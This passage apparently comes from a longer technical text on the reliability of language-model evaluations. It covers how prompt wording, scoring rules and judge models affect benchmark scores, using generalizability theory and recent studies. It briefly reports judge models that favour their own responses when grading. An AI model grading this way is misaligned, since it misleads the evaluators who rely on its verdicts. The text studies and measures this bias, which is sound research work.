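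The residual covariance in the example mixes the strengths and weaknesses of particular models on particular items with chance variation. Repeated runs would separate these two sources, provided the evaluator analyses each response individually. A two-by-two table of correctness and compliance shows the association for individual responses, but the invented table in the second section pooled 100 questions. Its association could therefore arise because both scores were higher on the easier questions, even if they were unrelated within each question.

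Even a well-estimated covariance has several possible explanations. Low accuracy and low compliance on hard tasks could both result from long responses. A negative residual could mean that meeting the constraint used capacity needed for the task, or that the grader could not find the right answer in an unusual format. A positive correlation across models might reflect general ability, or developers training for both skills. The number of models also limits precision. With eight models, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, even if the study measures each model's universe scores perfectly.

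Finding the cause requires changing one condition at a time. An evaluator could write an easy and a hard version of each question, and ask both with and without a word limit. Comparing accuracy with and without the limit would show the limit's effect, and comparing compliance on the easy and hard versions would show the effect of difficulty. The limit might lower accuracy more on the hard versions, though this can depend on whether the evaluator measures the drop in percentage points or as a proportion of accuracy without the limit. To test whether response length is responsible, the evaluator could ask for the same number of sentences in every condition and replace the word limit with a constraint such as a ban on commas.

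## Prompt phrasing

Even when an experiment changes only one condition at a time, the wording of each condition can affect the result. If a model follows "at most 100 words" on an easy question but violates "do not go over 100 words" on a hard one, either the difficulty or the wording could be responsible. To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator needs a rule for deciding which wordings count as the same prompt.

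### Which wordings count as the same prompt

For compliance, two prompts are phrasings of each other if exactly the same responses would satisfy both. A program that checks responses to one prompt can then check responses to the other without any change to its settings. Small edits can fail this test, as these rewordings of "Explain photosynthesis in at most 100 words" show:

| Rewording | Same prompt? |
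|---|---|
| "Explain photosynthesis. Do not go over 100 words." | Yes |
| "Using no more than 100 words, explain photosynthesis." | Yes |
| "Explain photosynthesis in under 100 words." | No, because a response of exactly 100 words now fails |
| "Explain photosynthesis in around 100 words." | No, because a 50-word response now fails |
| "Explain photosynthesis in at most 100 words, with an example." | No, because the example is a new requirement |
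| "Explain photosynthesis to a child in at most 100 words." | No, because the task has changed |

The last four prompts are different items. If a model does worse on one of them, the new requirement may be the reason.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on altered versions of well-known benchmarks, using a looser rule for alterations. It allows any change that preserves the correct answer and the information needed to find it. This rule works for tests of knowledge but not for tests of compliance, because deleting "reply with the letter only" leaves the correct answer unchanged but removes a constraint.

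*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a stricter rule. A language model rewrote 285 prompts under instructions to keep every number, keep both options in the same order, and add no new hazards, moral rules or options. Screening left 262 rewrites, and none of the four models tested on them showed a statistically reliable change in behaviour. This result applies only to careful rewrites of this kind, and other wordings could still have an effect.

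Strict rules can leave an evaluator with phrasings that hardly differ, which understate the effect of phrasing. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unsampled Truth* that variants a model cannot distinguish would produce no measurable effect. If three of four phrasings are practically identical, the estimated phrasing variance will on average be half the true value, because the set contains only two different wordings.

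Paraphrases written by a language model may also be too uniform. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases standardize the language, which makes questions easier for other models. Real users write in fragments, misspell words and add the word limit as an afterthought. An evaluator who wants results that generalize to those users should start from their wordings and discard any that change the requirements.

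### Average effects and interactions

A wording can lower compliance on every prompt, or help on some and hurt on others. Suppose a model responds to four prompts in four wordings each and passes 12 times out of 16. The four failures might all come from one bad wording, which the evaluator could avoid. Or each prompt might fail under a different wording, in which case every wording has a pass rate of 75%. The first pattern is an average effect of phrasing, and the second is an interaction between phrasing and prompt.

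Romanou and colleagues split the variance of each model's results with this formula:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the item, and P is the version of the prompt. The first term is the variance in average success between items, and the second is the average variance between versions of the same item. In both patterns in the example, every item has a success rate of 75%, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The formula treats versions as nested in items, so it cannot distinguish a bad wording from an interaction.

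Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of change to the prompts in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, added personas and paraphrases. The variance attributed to the prompt was about half of the total for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They call this an upper bound on the prompt's effect because they ran each version only once and could not separate the effect from chance.

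The published accuracies for each kind of change show that average effects account for very little of this variance. Across the original and the 15 changed versions, the variance of Qwen3-32B's average accuracy is about 0.0005, or roughly 0.3% of the total variance of its individual results, which is about 0.16. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest drop, the figure is about 2%. The rest of the variance between versions comes from chance and from particular questions on which the result changed. A benchmark average can therefore stay almost constant while many individual results change. These changes matter little when ranking models over thousands of prompts, but they matter a great deal to a user who has only one prompt.

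### IFEval++

Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to test whether models follow instructions consistently across similar prompts. They expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a case of ten by adding nine variants written by a language model, three of each of three kinds.

- A rephrasing keeps the task and the constraints and changes only the words.
- A distractor variant adds a constraint that is compatible with the others. The program still checks only the original constraints.
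- A reconfigured variant changes the details of a constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If the constraint has no details to change, as with JSON output, the variant changes the task instead.

To remove faulty variants, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each prompt with the scoring program's code and asked it to look for contradictions and mismatches. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts in which another model had planted errors, though accidental errors may be harder to spot. Dong and colleagues also repaired some of IFEval's original prompts, including one that asked for the letter "o" at least six times while the program required fewer than six.

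Their measure, reliable@k, counts a case as a success only if the model passes all k of its prompts:

reliable@k = I( Σⱼ is_passed(yⱼ) = k ), with j from 1 to k

Here yⱼ is the response to the jth prompt, and I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over all 541 cases. With k = 1 and only the original prompts, the score is ordinary accuracy.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. The table shows four of them, including the most and least reliable overall. Each set of four prompts consists of the original and three variants of one kind. All figures are percentages.

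| Model | Original | All four, rephrasing | All four, distractor | All four, reconfigured | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Only the rephrasing set isolates the effect of wording, so the fair comparison is between GPT-5's 95.9% on the original prompts and its 90.4% on all four prompts in that set. Its score of 78.4% on all ten prompts also reflects added constraints and changed numbers, which make a prompt a different item.

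Even this drop of 5.5 points is not the average effect of rewording, because a score that requires every prompt to pass can only fall as prompts are added. GPT-5 may also have passed reworded versions of some prompts it originally failed. From these two figures alone, its average pass rate on the reworded prompts could be anywhere from 90.4% to 98.2%, so rewording might have raised compliance on average.

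*RAIN-Merging* (2026) reports average accuracy instead, on 200 IFEval prompts and 600 paraphrases of them. A reasoning model complied notably less often with the paraphrases than with the originals. After the researchers merged it with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, its accuracy on the paraphrases was 1.01 times its accuracy on the originals. The average effect of paraphrasing therefore differs even between closely related models.

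Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times to compare the effect of rewording with chance variation. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten runs on 85.6% of the original prompts, but passed the original and all nine variants in only 71.0% of cases. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing, because six of the nine variants change more than the wording, and the repeated runs used random sampling while the variant tests normally used the model's most probable output.

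The results varied widely by constraint. Averaged over six models, compliance with the requirement to write only in capitals was 79.7% on individual prompts but 38.7% on all ten. For the requirement to include a title, the figures were 99.1% and 96.0%. A phrasing study based mainly on titles would make models look very stable. However, the breakdown combines all three kinds of variant, so it does not show which constraints are sensitive to wording alone.

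### When the scoring rule expects one format

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how evaluators score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first used log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers. They then had the model write an answer and had a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check whether it matched the correct one.

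With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 with the judge. Rankings of the four open models also became more stable, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Eight of the 12 templates label the options with letters and four use numbers. Suppose a model knows the answer to 90% of the questions whatever the template, but the scoring rule compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The model would score 90% with the letter templates but about 25%, the same as random guessing, with the number templates, where those letters are irrelevant. The standard deviation across templates would be 0.31, close to Gemma-2's 0.28, although the model's knowledge had not changed. This does not prove that the same thing happened to Gemma-2,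 but it shows that a scoring rule tied to one answer format can make a format difference look like a large effect of phrasing.

A program that recognizes equivalent expressions can work as well as a judge model. When Hua and colleagues used one on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the rank correlation between templates was 0.96, the same as with the judge. But on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation among the four open models was only 0.50 even with the judge, up from 0.15.

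Answers to individual questions can vary across templates even when the standard deviation of average accuracy is small. Human annotators graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The result was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. If 14% of 1,000 questions were unstable, and each passed half the time independently of the others, average accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.006. The reported 0.005 is therefore compatible with a substantial interaction between template and question.

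The scoring rule in *Brittlebench*, which accepted an answer only inside a special tag, probably also explains part of the paper's largest drop. Romanou and colleagues report that changes to the prompt lowered average performance by up to about 21%. That figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% with five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. When the prompt also included worked examples, accuracy fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would score more than 20%, so many replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read, and some of the drop may be compliance errors recorded as wrong answers.

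Paraphrases had much smaller effects. The worst of three paraphrase types lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5, while all three raised it by two to three points for Llama 3.1 8B.

### How far the two studies conflict

The 12 templates in Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice tests varied both the wording and the required answer format. Five required a particular form of reply, such as "I have chosen option B" or "Answer: B". The judge was instructed to consider only the selected answer, so a bare "B" would pass under all five. That is right for a test of science knowledge, but a compliance test must count the bare "B" as an error. By ignoring format, a semantic judge removes false phrasing effects on correctness but also hides compliance errors.

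IFEval++ provides no evidence on whether rewording affects correctness, because Dong and colleagues did not score content. Hua and colleagues did not check whether replies had the requested form, so their study provides no evidence on whether rewording affects compliance. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other on either question.

The two studies also summarize their results differently. Hua and colleagues emphasize the standard deviation of average accuracy, which stays small when gains and losses on different questions cancel out. Dong and colleagues report the share of cases that pass every version, so gains on some cases can't offset losses on others. The figures are fairly close on a more comparable measure, how often an item keeps the same result. Gemma-2 did so on 86% of items across 12 templates on ARC-Challenge, and GPT-5 on at least 90.4% across the four prompts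 in the rephrasing set. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but both studies found that the results on some items change with the prompt.

Hua and colleagues' argument raises a fair doubt about IFEval++, which uses IFEval's strict scoring. Formatting marks may have caused some false failures on reworded prompts, and applying the loose rule to the same responses would show how many failures could be false for this reason. A more decisive study would keep the required answer format the same in every phrasing, reword everything else, and score content and compliance separately. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that average accuracy would hardly change, but whether average compliance would be as stable is unknown.

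### Wording, layout and order

Studies that apply several kinds of change generally find that wording matters less than layout. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families on factual questions and opinion surveys. It measured consistency as the share of versions of an item that received its most common answer. Average consistency was 0.94 for synonym substitutions, 0.91 for paraphrased instructions, 0.81 for layout changes and 0.41 for reordered options. The last figure could be too low if the study compared option letters, because a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent when that option's letter changed.

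*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), by contrast, found that details such as whether a prompt used spaces or tabs had only a minor effect, and that different kinds of change acted like interchangeable sources of noise. The studies may disagree partly because they tested different changes, since shuffling the options alters a question much more than replacing a space with a tab.

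A consistent drop in accuracy does not necessarily affect rankings. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing the vocabulary lowered the scores of nearly all the models it tested. Changing the sentence structure barely affected the rankings on MMLU, where the rank correlation between original and reworded questions was 0.99. The correlation was 0.87 on SQuAD and AMEGA, two benchmarks with free-text answers. Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but this counts even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. The average rank correlation was 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.63 to 0.67 when they added quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

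### Models that react differently

Rankings change when models react differently to the same wording. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, looked for such differences by translating the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from English into three other languages. (A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives to a model.) Four models then responded to 22 English user messages, each designed to test one instruction. The table shows average adherence on a scale from 0 to 1:

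| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| Average | 0.790 | 0.788 | 0.748 | 0.759 |

English and Mandarin have almost the same average, but Claude Haiku did 0.07 better in English and Mistral did 0.09 better in Mandarin. An evaluator who saw only the averages would conclude that the choice between the two languages does not matter.

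Mason also describes a three-way interaction between model, language and instruction. On an instruction not to use the to-do list tool while saving code changes, Claude Haiku scored 1.00 in English and 0.00 in Mandarin, while Gemini scored the reverse. However, in a later experiment in the same paper, Gemini scored 0.00 in every language, even with the original wording. With only three trials per message, such a reversal may not be stable.

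Some translations changed the instruction. The Spanish version translated "Explore", the name of a tool, as an ordinary verb, and the Mandarin version put "prefer" in bold. A language model produced the translations, and no native speakers checked them. The differences between languages therefore partly reflect these translation errors.

In a further test, Mason kept the same languages but rewrote the to-do list instruction as a plain list of what was disabled and what was required. The variance of the instruction's scores across languages fell by 81%, and Claude Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0.00 to 1.00. The fall in variance was larger than for any of the 21 instructions that Mason left unchanged, which gives a p-value of 1/22, or 0.045. This result is suggestive, but it comes from one instruction, and most of the effect came from one model.

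A crossed design can compare the parts of a prompt directly. Schwager and colleagues asked 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters to answer personality questionnaires in the role of a described person. They combined five personas with five versions each of the persona's description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options, which gave 3,125 prompts per item. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. For many items, these four parts together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona, which the questionnaire was supposed to detect.

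Unreadable replies cannot fully explain these shifts. The study used the probabilities of the permitted answers, and two of the larger Qwen3 models gave less than 2.2% of their probability to anything else, but their answers shifted too. However, the five instructions differed in more than wording. One told the model to make its best guess if unsure, and another gave an example of a personality trait, so under a strict rule these would be different prompts.

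Schwager and colleagues estimated only the average effect of each part. Because the design is fully crossed, their data could also show whether, for example, Roman numerals cause trouble only with certain instructions. They left such interactions in the unexplained variation, which was large. An instruction-following study could use the same layout, with constraints in place of personas, and estimate the interactions too.

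How researchers choose the phrasings also affects the result. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* describes an automated search for small edits to MMLU questions that change one model's answer but not other models' answers. The search found many such edits, so some phrasings do put one particular model at a disadvantage. However, it is weak evidence of how often users write such phrasings, because it keeps only the edits that work. The variance between phrasings selected this way would greatly overestimate the variance in ordinary use, so evaluators should choose their phrasings before they see any model's responses.

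## Grader error

Two graders can mark the same response differently even when the phrasings are chosen in advance. Suppose a model answers the photosynthesis prompt with a five-word title and 97 words of text. A program that counts every word fails the response, while a person who doesn't count the title passes it.

Graders make several kinds of error. The table gives an example of each, the term of the variance model that contains it, and what a study needs to detect it.

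| Kind of error | Example | Term | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | One judge fails borderline responses from every model | Grader | Two or more graders scoring the same responses |
| Disagreement about particular items | One judge counts titles as words, and an equally strict judge counts chemical symbols | Item × grader | Two or more graders scoring the same responses |
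| Favouring particular models | A judge overlooks extra words in responses from its own company's model | Model × grader | Two or more graders, several models and many items |
| Inconsistency between runs | A judge passes a response, then fails it when asked again | Residual | Repeated gradings of one response |
| Bias that all graders share | No judge can count accurately, so all of them pass 104 words | None of the grader terms | Human labels, or responses with known errors |

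A variance decomposition can estimate everything in the table except shared bias.

### Programs with the wrong rule

A checking program always gives the same response the same verdict, so it adds no inconsistency between runs. It can still apply the wrong rule every time, like the IFEval program that required fewer than six uses of a letter when the prompt specified at least six.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders used in training, found that programs that check answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Acceptance also varied with the settings, as four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to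 the correct ones. One program also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

A study that used only one of those configurations would find perfect agreement between runs. Adding a second would reveal the disagreement, but not which configuration was right.

These figures cover the grading of answers, not constraints. No published audit appears to compare IFEval's programs with human labels, so the programs' error rate is unknown. The gap between strict and loose scores doesn't measure it either, because some of the extra passes under the loose rule are themselves errors.

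Programs also can't check a constraint such as "use a friendly tone", which needs a person or a judge model. A judge model can ignore harmless differences in format that would cause a program to grade wrongly, but it can also miss a plain violation. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical work. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of judge models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The combined figure would have been 96% if their misses were independent, so the checker and the judges rarely missed the same faults. However, combining graders in this way fails a correct response if either of them wrongly flags it.

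### Severity and favouritism

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversation. The same five models then judged all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The columns of the table are the judges:

| Model tested | Qwen | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
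| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |
| Mean | 7.96 | 8.79 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 7.79 | 8.22 |

The bottom row shows the judges' severity, with Gemini giving the same answers an average of 8.99 and GPT 7.55. An analysis of variance on the 25 averages gives a variance component of 0.44 for the models, 0.34 for the judges' severity and 0.33 for the model × judge interaction, which here includes a little sampling error. With one judge, the generalizability coefficient would be 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.33) = 0.57. Five models and five judges are too few for a precise estimate, but the interaction is clearly large, and three different models ranked first depending on the judge.

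As a judge, Qwen gave its own answers 8.02, which is 1.15 points more than the row and column averages predict. This could be favouritism, or it could arise because Qwen barely distinguished good answers from bad ones, giving every model between 7.87 and 8.02. A judge with such a narrow range scores the weakest model higher than the averages predict, and the weakest model here was Qwen itself. The model × judge component cannot separate the two explanations.

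Item response theory, another method from educational testing, has a separate parameter for how well a judge discriminates. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the form

P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where Y is the judge's mark, θ is the quality of the response, βₖ is the quality at which the judge is as likely as not to give a mark of k or more, and α is discrimination. A strict judge has high thresholds (β). A judge like Qwen has a low α, so its marks depend little on quality. Choi and colleagues fit separate values for each version of a judge's prompt. They warn against comparing α and β directly between judges that use different parts of the scale.

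Testing whether a judge favors its own responses requires knowing which of its verdicts are wrong. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used IFEval's programs as the reference and had 12 models both answer the prompts and judge the answers. They measured how often each judge passed a constraint that the response had violated, then divided the judge's rate for its own responses by its rate for responses from other model families. Dividing the rates removes the effect of the judge's general leniency, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

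The ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, Gemma 3 27B at 1.08 and Qwen3 235B at 1.30. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.47, but its interval was wide, from 0.48 to 2.53, because it made few such errors. Favouritism on checkable constraints therefore seems real but modest.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the ratio was below 1 for five of the 12 judges, but some of the others clearly favoured their own responses. After Pombal and colleagues adjusted for each judge's overall severity, GPT-5 scored its own responses 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. Judges showed comparatively little of this bias on criteria about following instructions.

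Averaging over several judges reduces the effects of both severity and favouritism, but having every judge mark every response is expensive. Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges so that each marks an equal share of a model's responses. They treat each judge as adding a constant offset to that model's scores, measured from the panel's average. The offsets sum to zero by definition, so they cancel when every judge appears equally often. With five gradings per question under either method, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of resamples with a single judge and 20% with rotation. The top three models were only 0.14 points apart, so some changes in first place were likely anyway.

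Rotating judges across responses estimates the panel's average score, including any bias that the whole panel shares. Because each response gets only one judge, an evaluator who wants the variance components still needs a crossed study, in which multiple judges grade the same responses.

### Disagreement about particular responses

Judges can be equally severe on average and still fail different responses. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two trained human raters with seven language models on 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. On the story-writing tasks, severity varied less among the models (variance component 0.036) than between the humans (0.091). But the residual variance, which includes disagreement about particular essays, was 0.311 for the models and 0.068 for the humans.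 With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.71 for the models and 0.81 for the humans.

The human severity figure is based on only two people. The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current judges may do better. The comparison still shows why similar average marks are weak evidence that graders agree.

Solomon Messing found a similar pattern in safety judging in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three judge models classified 141 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses came from four models and answered prompts about hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Each judge classified every response eight times under each combination of five instruction versions and three temperatures (settings for how random the output is), which gave 50,760 verdicts in total.

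In the April 2026 version, the item × judge interaction accounted for 43.9% of the total variance, while instruction wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Leaving out each judge in turn gave shares of 33% to 45%, so the result did not depend on any one judge. The judges agreed about most responses, and 94% of verdicts were "safe". Their disagreement came from a few borderline cases. The interaction's share rises to 87% when the variance is analyzed on a log-odds scale.

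The latest version instead reports shares of the variance of the average score. Severity is now the largest source at 43.8%, followed by item × judge at 16.7% and prompt × judge at 12.4%. Wording on its own contributes less than 0.5%.

The change from single verdicts to averages could explain much of the difference between the versions. Averaging over 141 items divides the item × judge variance by 141 but leaves the severity variance unchanged. If item × judge made up 43.9% of the variance of single verdicts, a severity component of 0.8% would produce the two sources' proportions in the latest version. A judge's quirks about particular responses therefore matter most for decisions based on individual verdicts, and its severity matters most for published averages.

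In these figures, "prompt" means the judge's instructions, so the small prompt component doesn't show how tested models react to different wordings of a constraint. Each item is a response from a particular model, so the item × judge component combines disagreement about hazards with any tendency of judges to favour particular models. Messing notes that the analysis doesn't estimate the interaction between judge and tested model.

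Messing also regards the prompt component as a lower bound, because paraphrases written by a language model understate prompt variance. Instructions that different researchers wrote independently would probably vary more.

The results were very different for MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions are scored with an answer key rather than a judge. In the latest version, the choice of questions accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average score and the choice of prompt for 2.7%. These figures exclude one prompt that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. As in the templates that Hua and colleagues tested, a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring rule can look like a large effect of phrasing.

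On MMLU, adding questions would reduce the error most. On the safety benchmark, doubling the number of items would also reduce the error, but using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance.

Disagreement between judges can also show which verdicts to distrust. In another of Messing's datasets, nine people and three judge models decided which country each of 50 responses favoured. The judge models were run under 45 combinations of model, prompt and temperature. The more their verdicts on a response varied, the less often they matched the human majority (a correlation of −0.68). An evaluator with a small budget for human grading could therefore spend much of it on the responses that divide the judges, but would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

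### The ceiling with one judge

In the safety study, the object of measurement is a response, but an evaluator who wants to rank models needs to know how much the judges disagree about models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated this from about 350,000 judgments, treating the tested system as the object of measurement.

When every judge marks every system on every item, relative error is

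σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/n_i + σ²(mg)/n_g + σ²(mig)/(n_i n_g) + σ²(e)/(n_i n_g n_r)

where m is the system, i the item, g the judge, e the variation between gradings, and each n is a number of items, judges or repeats. With one judge, n_g is 1. As the number of items grows without limit, every term with n_i in the denominator shrinks to zero. Only σ²(mg) remains, so the generalizability coefficient approaches

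Eρ² → σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mg)]

Adding tasks, constraints or phrasings, however many, cannot raise the coefficient above this ceiling. In the worked decision study earlier, the model component was 0.010 and the model × grader component was 0.004, so the ceiling is 0.010 / 0.014 = 0.71.

Anand used nine judges to mark answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge, all chosen to test the effect of the judge. The ceiling was 0.600 with the full panel and 0.798 (interval 0.68 to 0.87) with only the six current judges. With 30 items, a coefficient of 0.8 would require 25 judges like those on the full panel, or five like the current ones.

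Both ceilings depend on the judges and the systems as well as on MT-Bench. A ceiling of 0.600 means that the model × judge variance is two thirds as large as the variance between systems, and 0.798 means that it is one quarter as large. This ratio depends on which judges an evaluator would accept, so the coefficient has no definite meaning until the evaluator names them. The 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and when Anand analysed the models alone, the nine-judge ceiling fell to 0.404.

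The marking scheme matters as well. When Anand replaced the general 0–5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, its ten-point scale and its reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. (This comparison used eight judges and matched material, and the second figure equals the six-judge ceiling by coincidence.)

Asking judges which of two answers was better produced a larger change. Four judges compared systems with a fixed opponent on shared questions, twice in each order. The ceiling was 0.986, although this estimate is based on only 11 systems. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This bias was larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected, but presenting every pair in both orders balances it.

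Pairwise judging is less useful for measuring compliance. If one response has 140 words and the other 180, a judge may correctly prefer the shorter one even though both exceed a 100-word limit. To estimate how often a model complies, a grader has to check each response against the constraint.

Confidence intervals that leave out variation between judges and prompts become more misleading as the data grow. Messing tested this with human preference votes and judge models' scores for the same pairs of answers. With one judge and one version of its prompt, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, because the extra comparisons narrowed the interval around that one judge's average.

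### A judge that agrees with itself

Evaluators often check a judge by running it again. Kishore's tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how little this can establish. Its data are simulated, so the figures illustrate the method and do not describe real judges. In the simulation, three judge models scored 120 requests written by learners of English, using four versions of the instructions with five runs of each, for a total of 7,200 ratings.

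Agreement between runs of the same judge and instructions was about 0.93. The generalizability coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74. Both figures come from the same variance components:

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Responses | 1.089 |
| Response × prompt | 0.052 |
| Response × judge | 0.154 |
| Response × prompt × judge | 0.072 |
| Variation between runs, with residual | 0.108 |

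The three interactions recur in every run that uses the same judge and prompt, so they count as signal in a comparison between runs, which gives 1.367 / 1.475 = 0.93. If another judge or prompt would have been equally acceptable, the interactions count as error, and the result is 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74.

Running one combination five times raised the coefficient only to 0.78. Four ratings from two judges with two prompts each raised it to 0.88.

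A judge's freedom also affects its consistency. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had judge models set the difficulty of 378 player actions in a simulated crisis exercise, then used fixed dice rolls to decide which actions succeeded. Rerunning a judge changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when it could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the number itself. By analogy, "at most 100 words" should produce steadier verdicts than "keep it brief", but Epstein did not test rubric grading and regards the extension to it as unproven.

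Changes in individual grades can also cancel out in an average. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook alone would have produced, but the number of successes changed by only eight.

Repeated runs are useless if they return saved replies. In Anand's study, the service that ran the judges was saving its responses, so 99.8% of the repeated gradings were initially copies of the first reply, and the judges appeared perfectly consistent. An evaluator should check that each repeat is a new reply before estimating the variation between runs.

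### Errors that all graders share

Kishore built a preference for long answers into all three simulated judges. On a scale from 0 to 5, an increase of one standard deviation in length, about 9.5 words, raised the judges' scores by 0.23 points relative to human ratings. Length correlated at 0.56 with the judges' scores and at 0.38 with human ratings.

Every judge had the same preference, so it did not appear as disagreement between them. The preference increased the variance between responses, which was 1.089 for the judges and 0.871 for the human raters, and so raised the generalizability coefficient. The judges' average also passed the usual tests of agreement with people, at a correlation of 0.88. Kishore detected the bias only by comparing the gap between the judges' and humans' scores with the length of each response.

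Real judges can also be reliable without being accurate. On a set of summaries that experts had rated, Anand expanded the design from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges. The generalizability coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. On average, the judges' top three systems never included more than 32% of the experts' top three, compared with 19% expected by chance.

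For compliance, a shared error can hide differences between models. Let f be the share of compliant responses that the graders wrongly fail, and h the share of violations that they wrongly pass. A model with a true compliance rate of p then has an observed rate of

(1 − f)p + h(1 − p)

and the observed difference between two models is (1 − f − h) times the true difference. If f is 5% and h is 30%, models that truly comply 95% and 85% of the time score 91.8% and 85.3%. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6.5. If h also differs between models, perhaps because some overrun the limit by only a few words, the error can change their order. In both cases, graders who make identical mistakes leave nothing in the grader terms.

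Judges on a varied panel are less likely to make the same mistakes. After adjusting for how judges used the scale, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between judges from different model families as within a family. Nine judges from one company may therefore provide far fewer than nine independent opinions.

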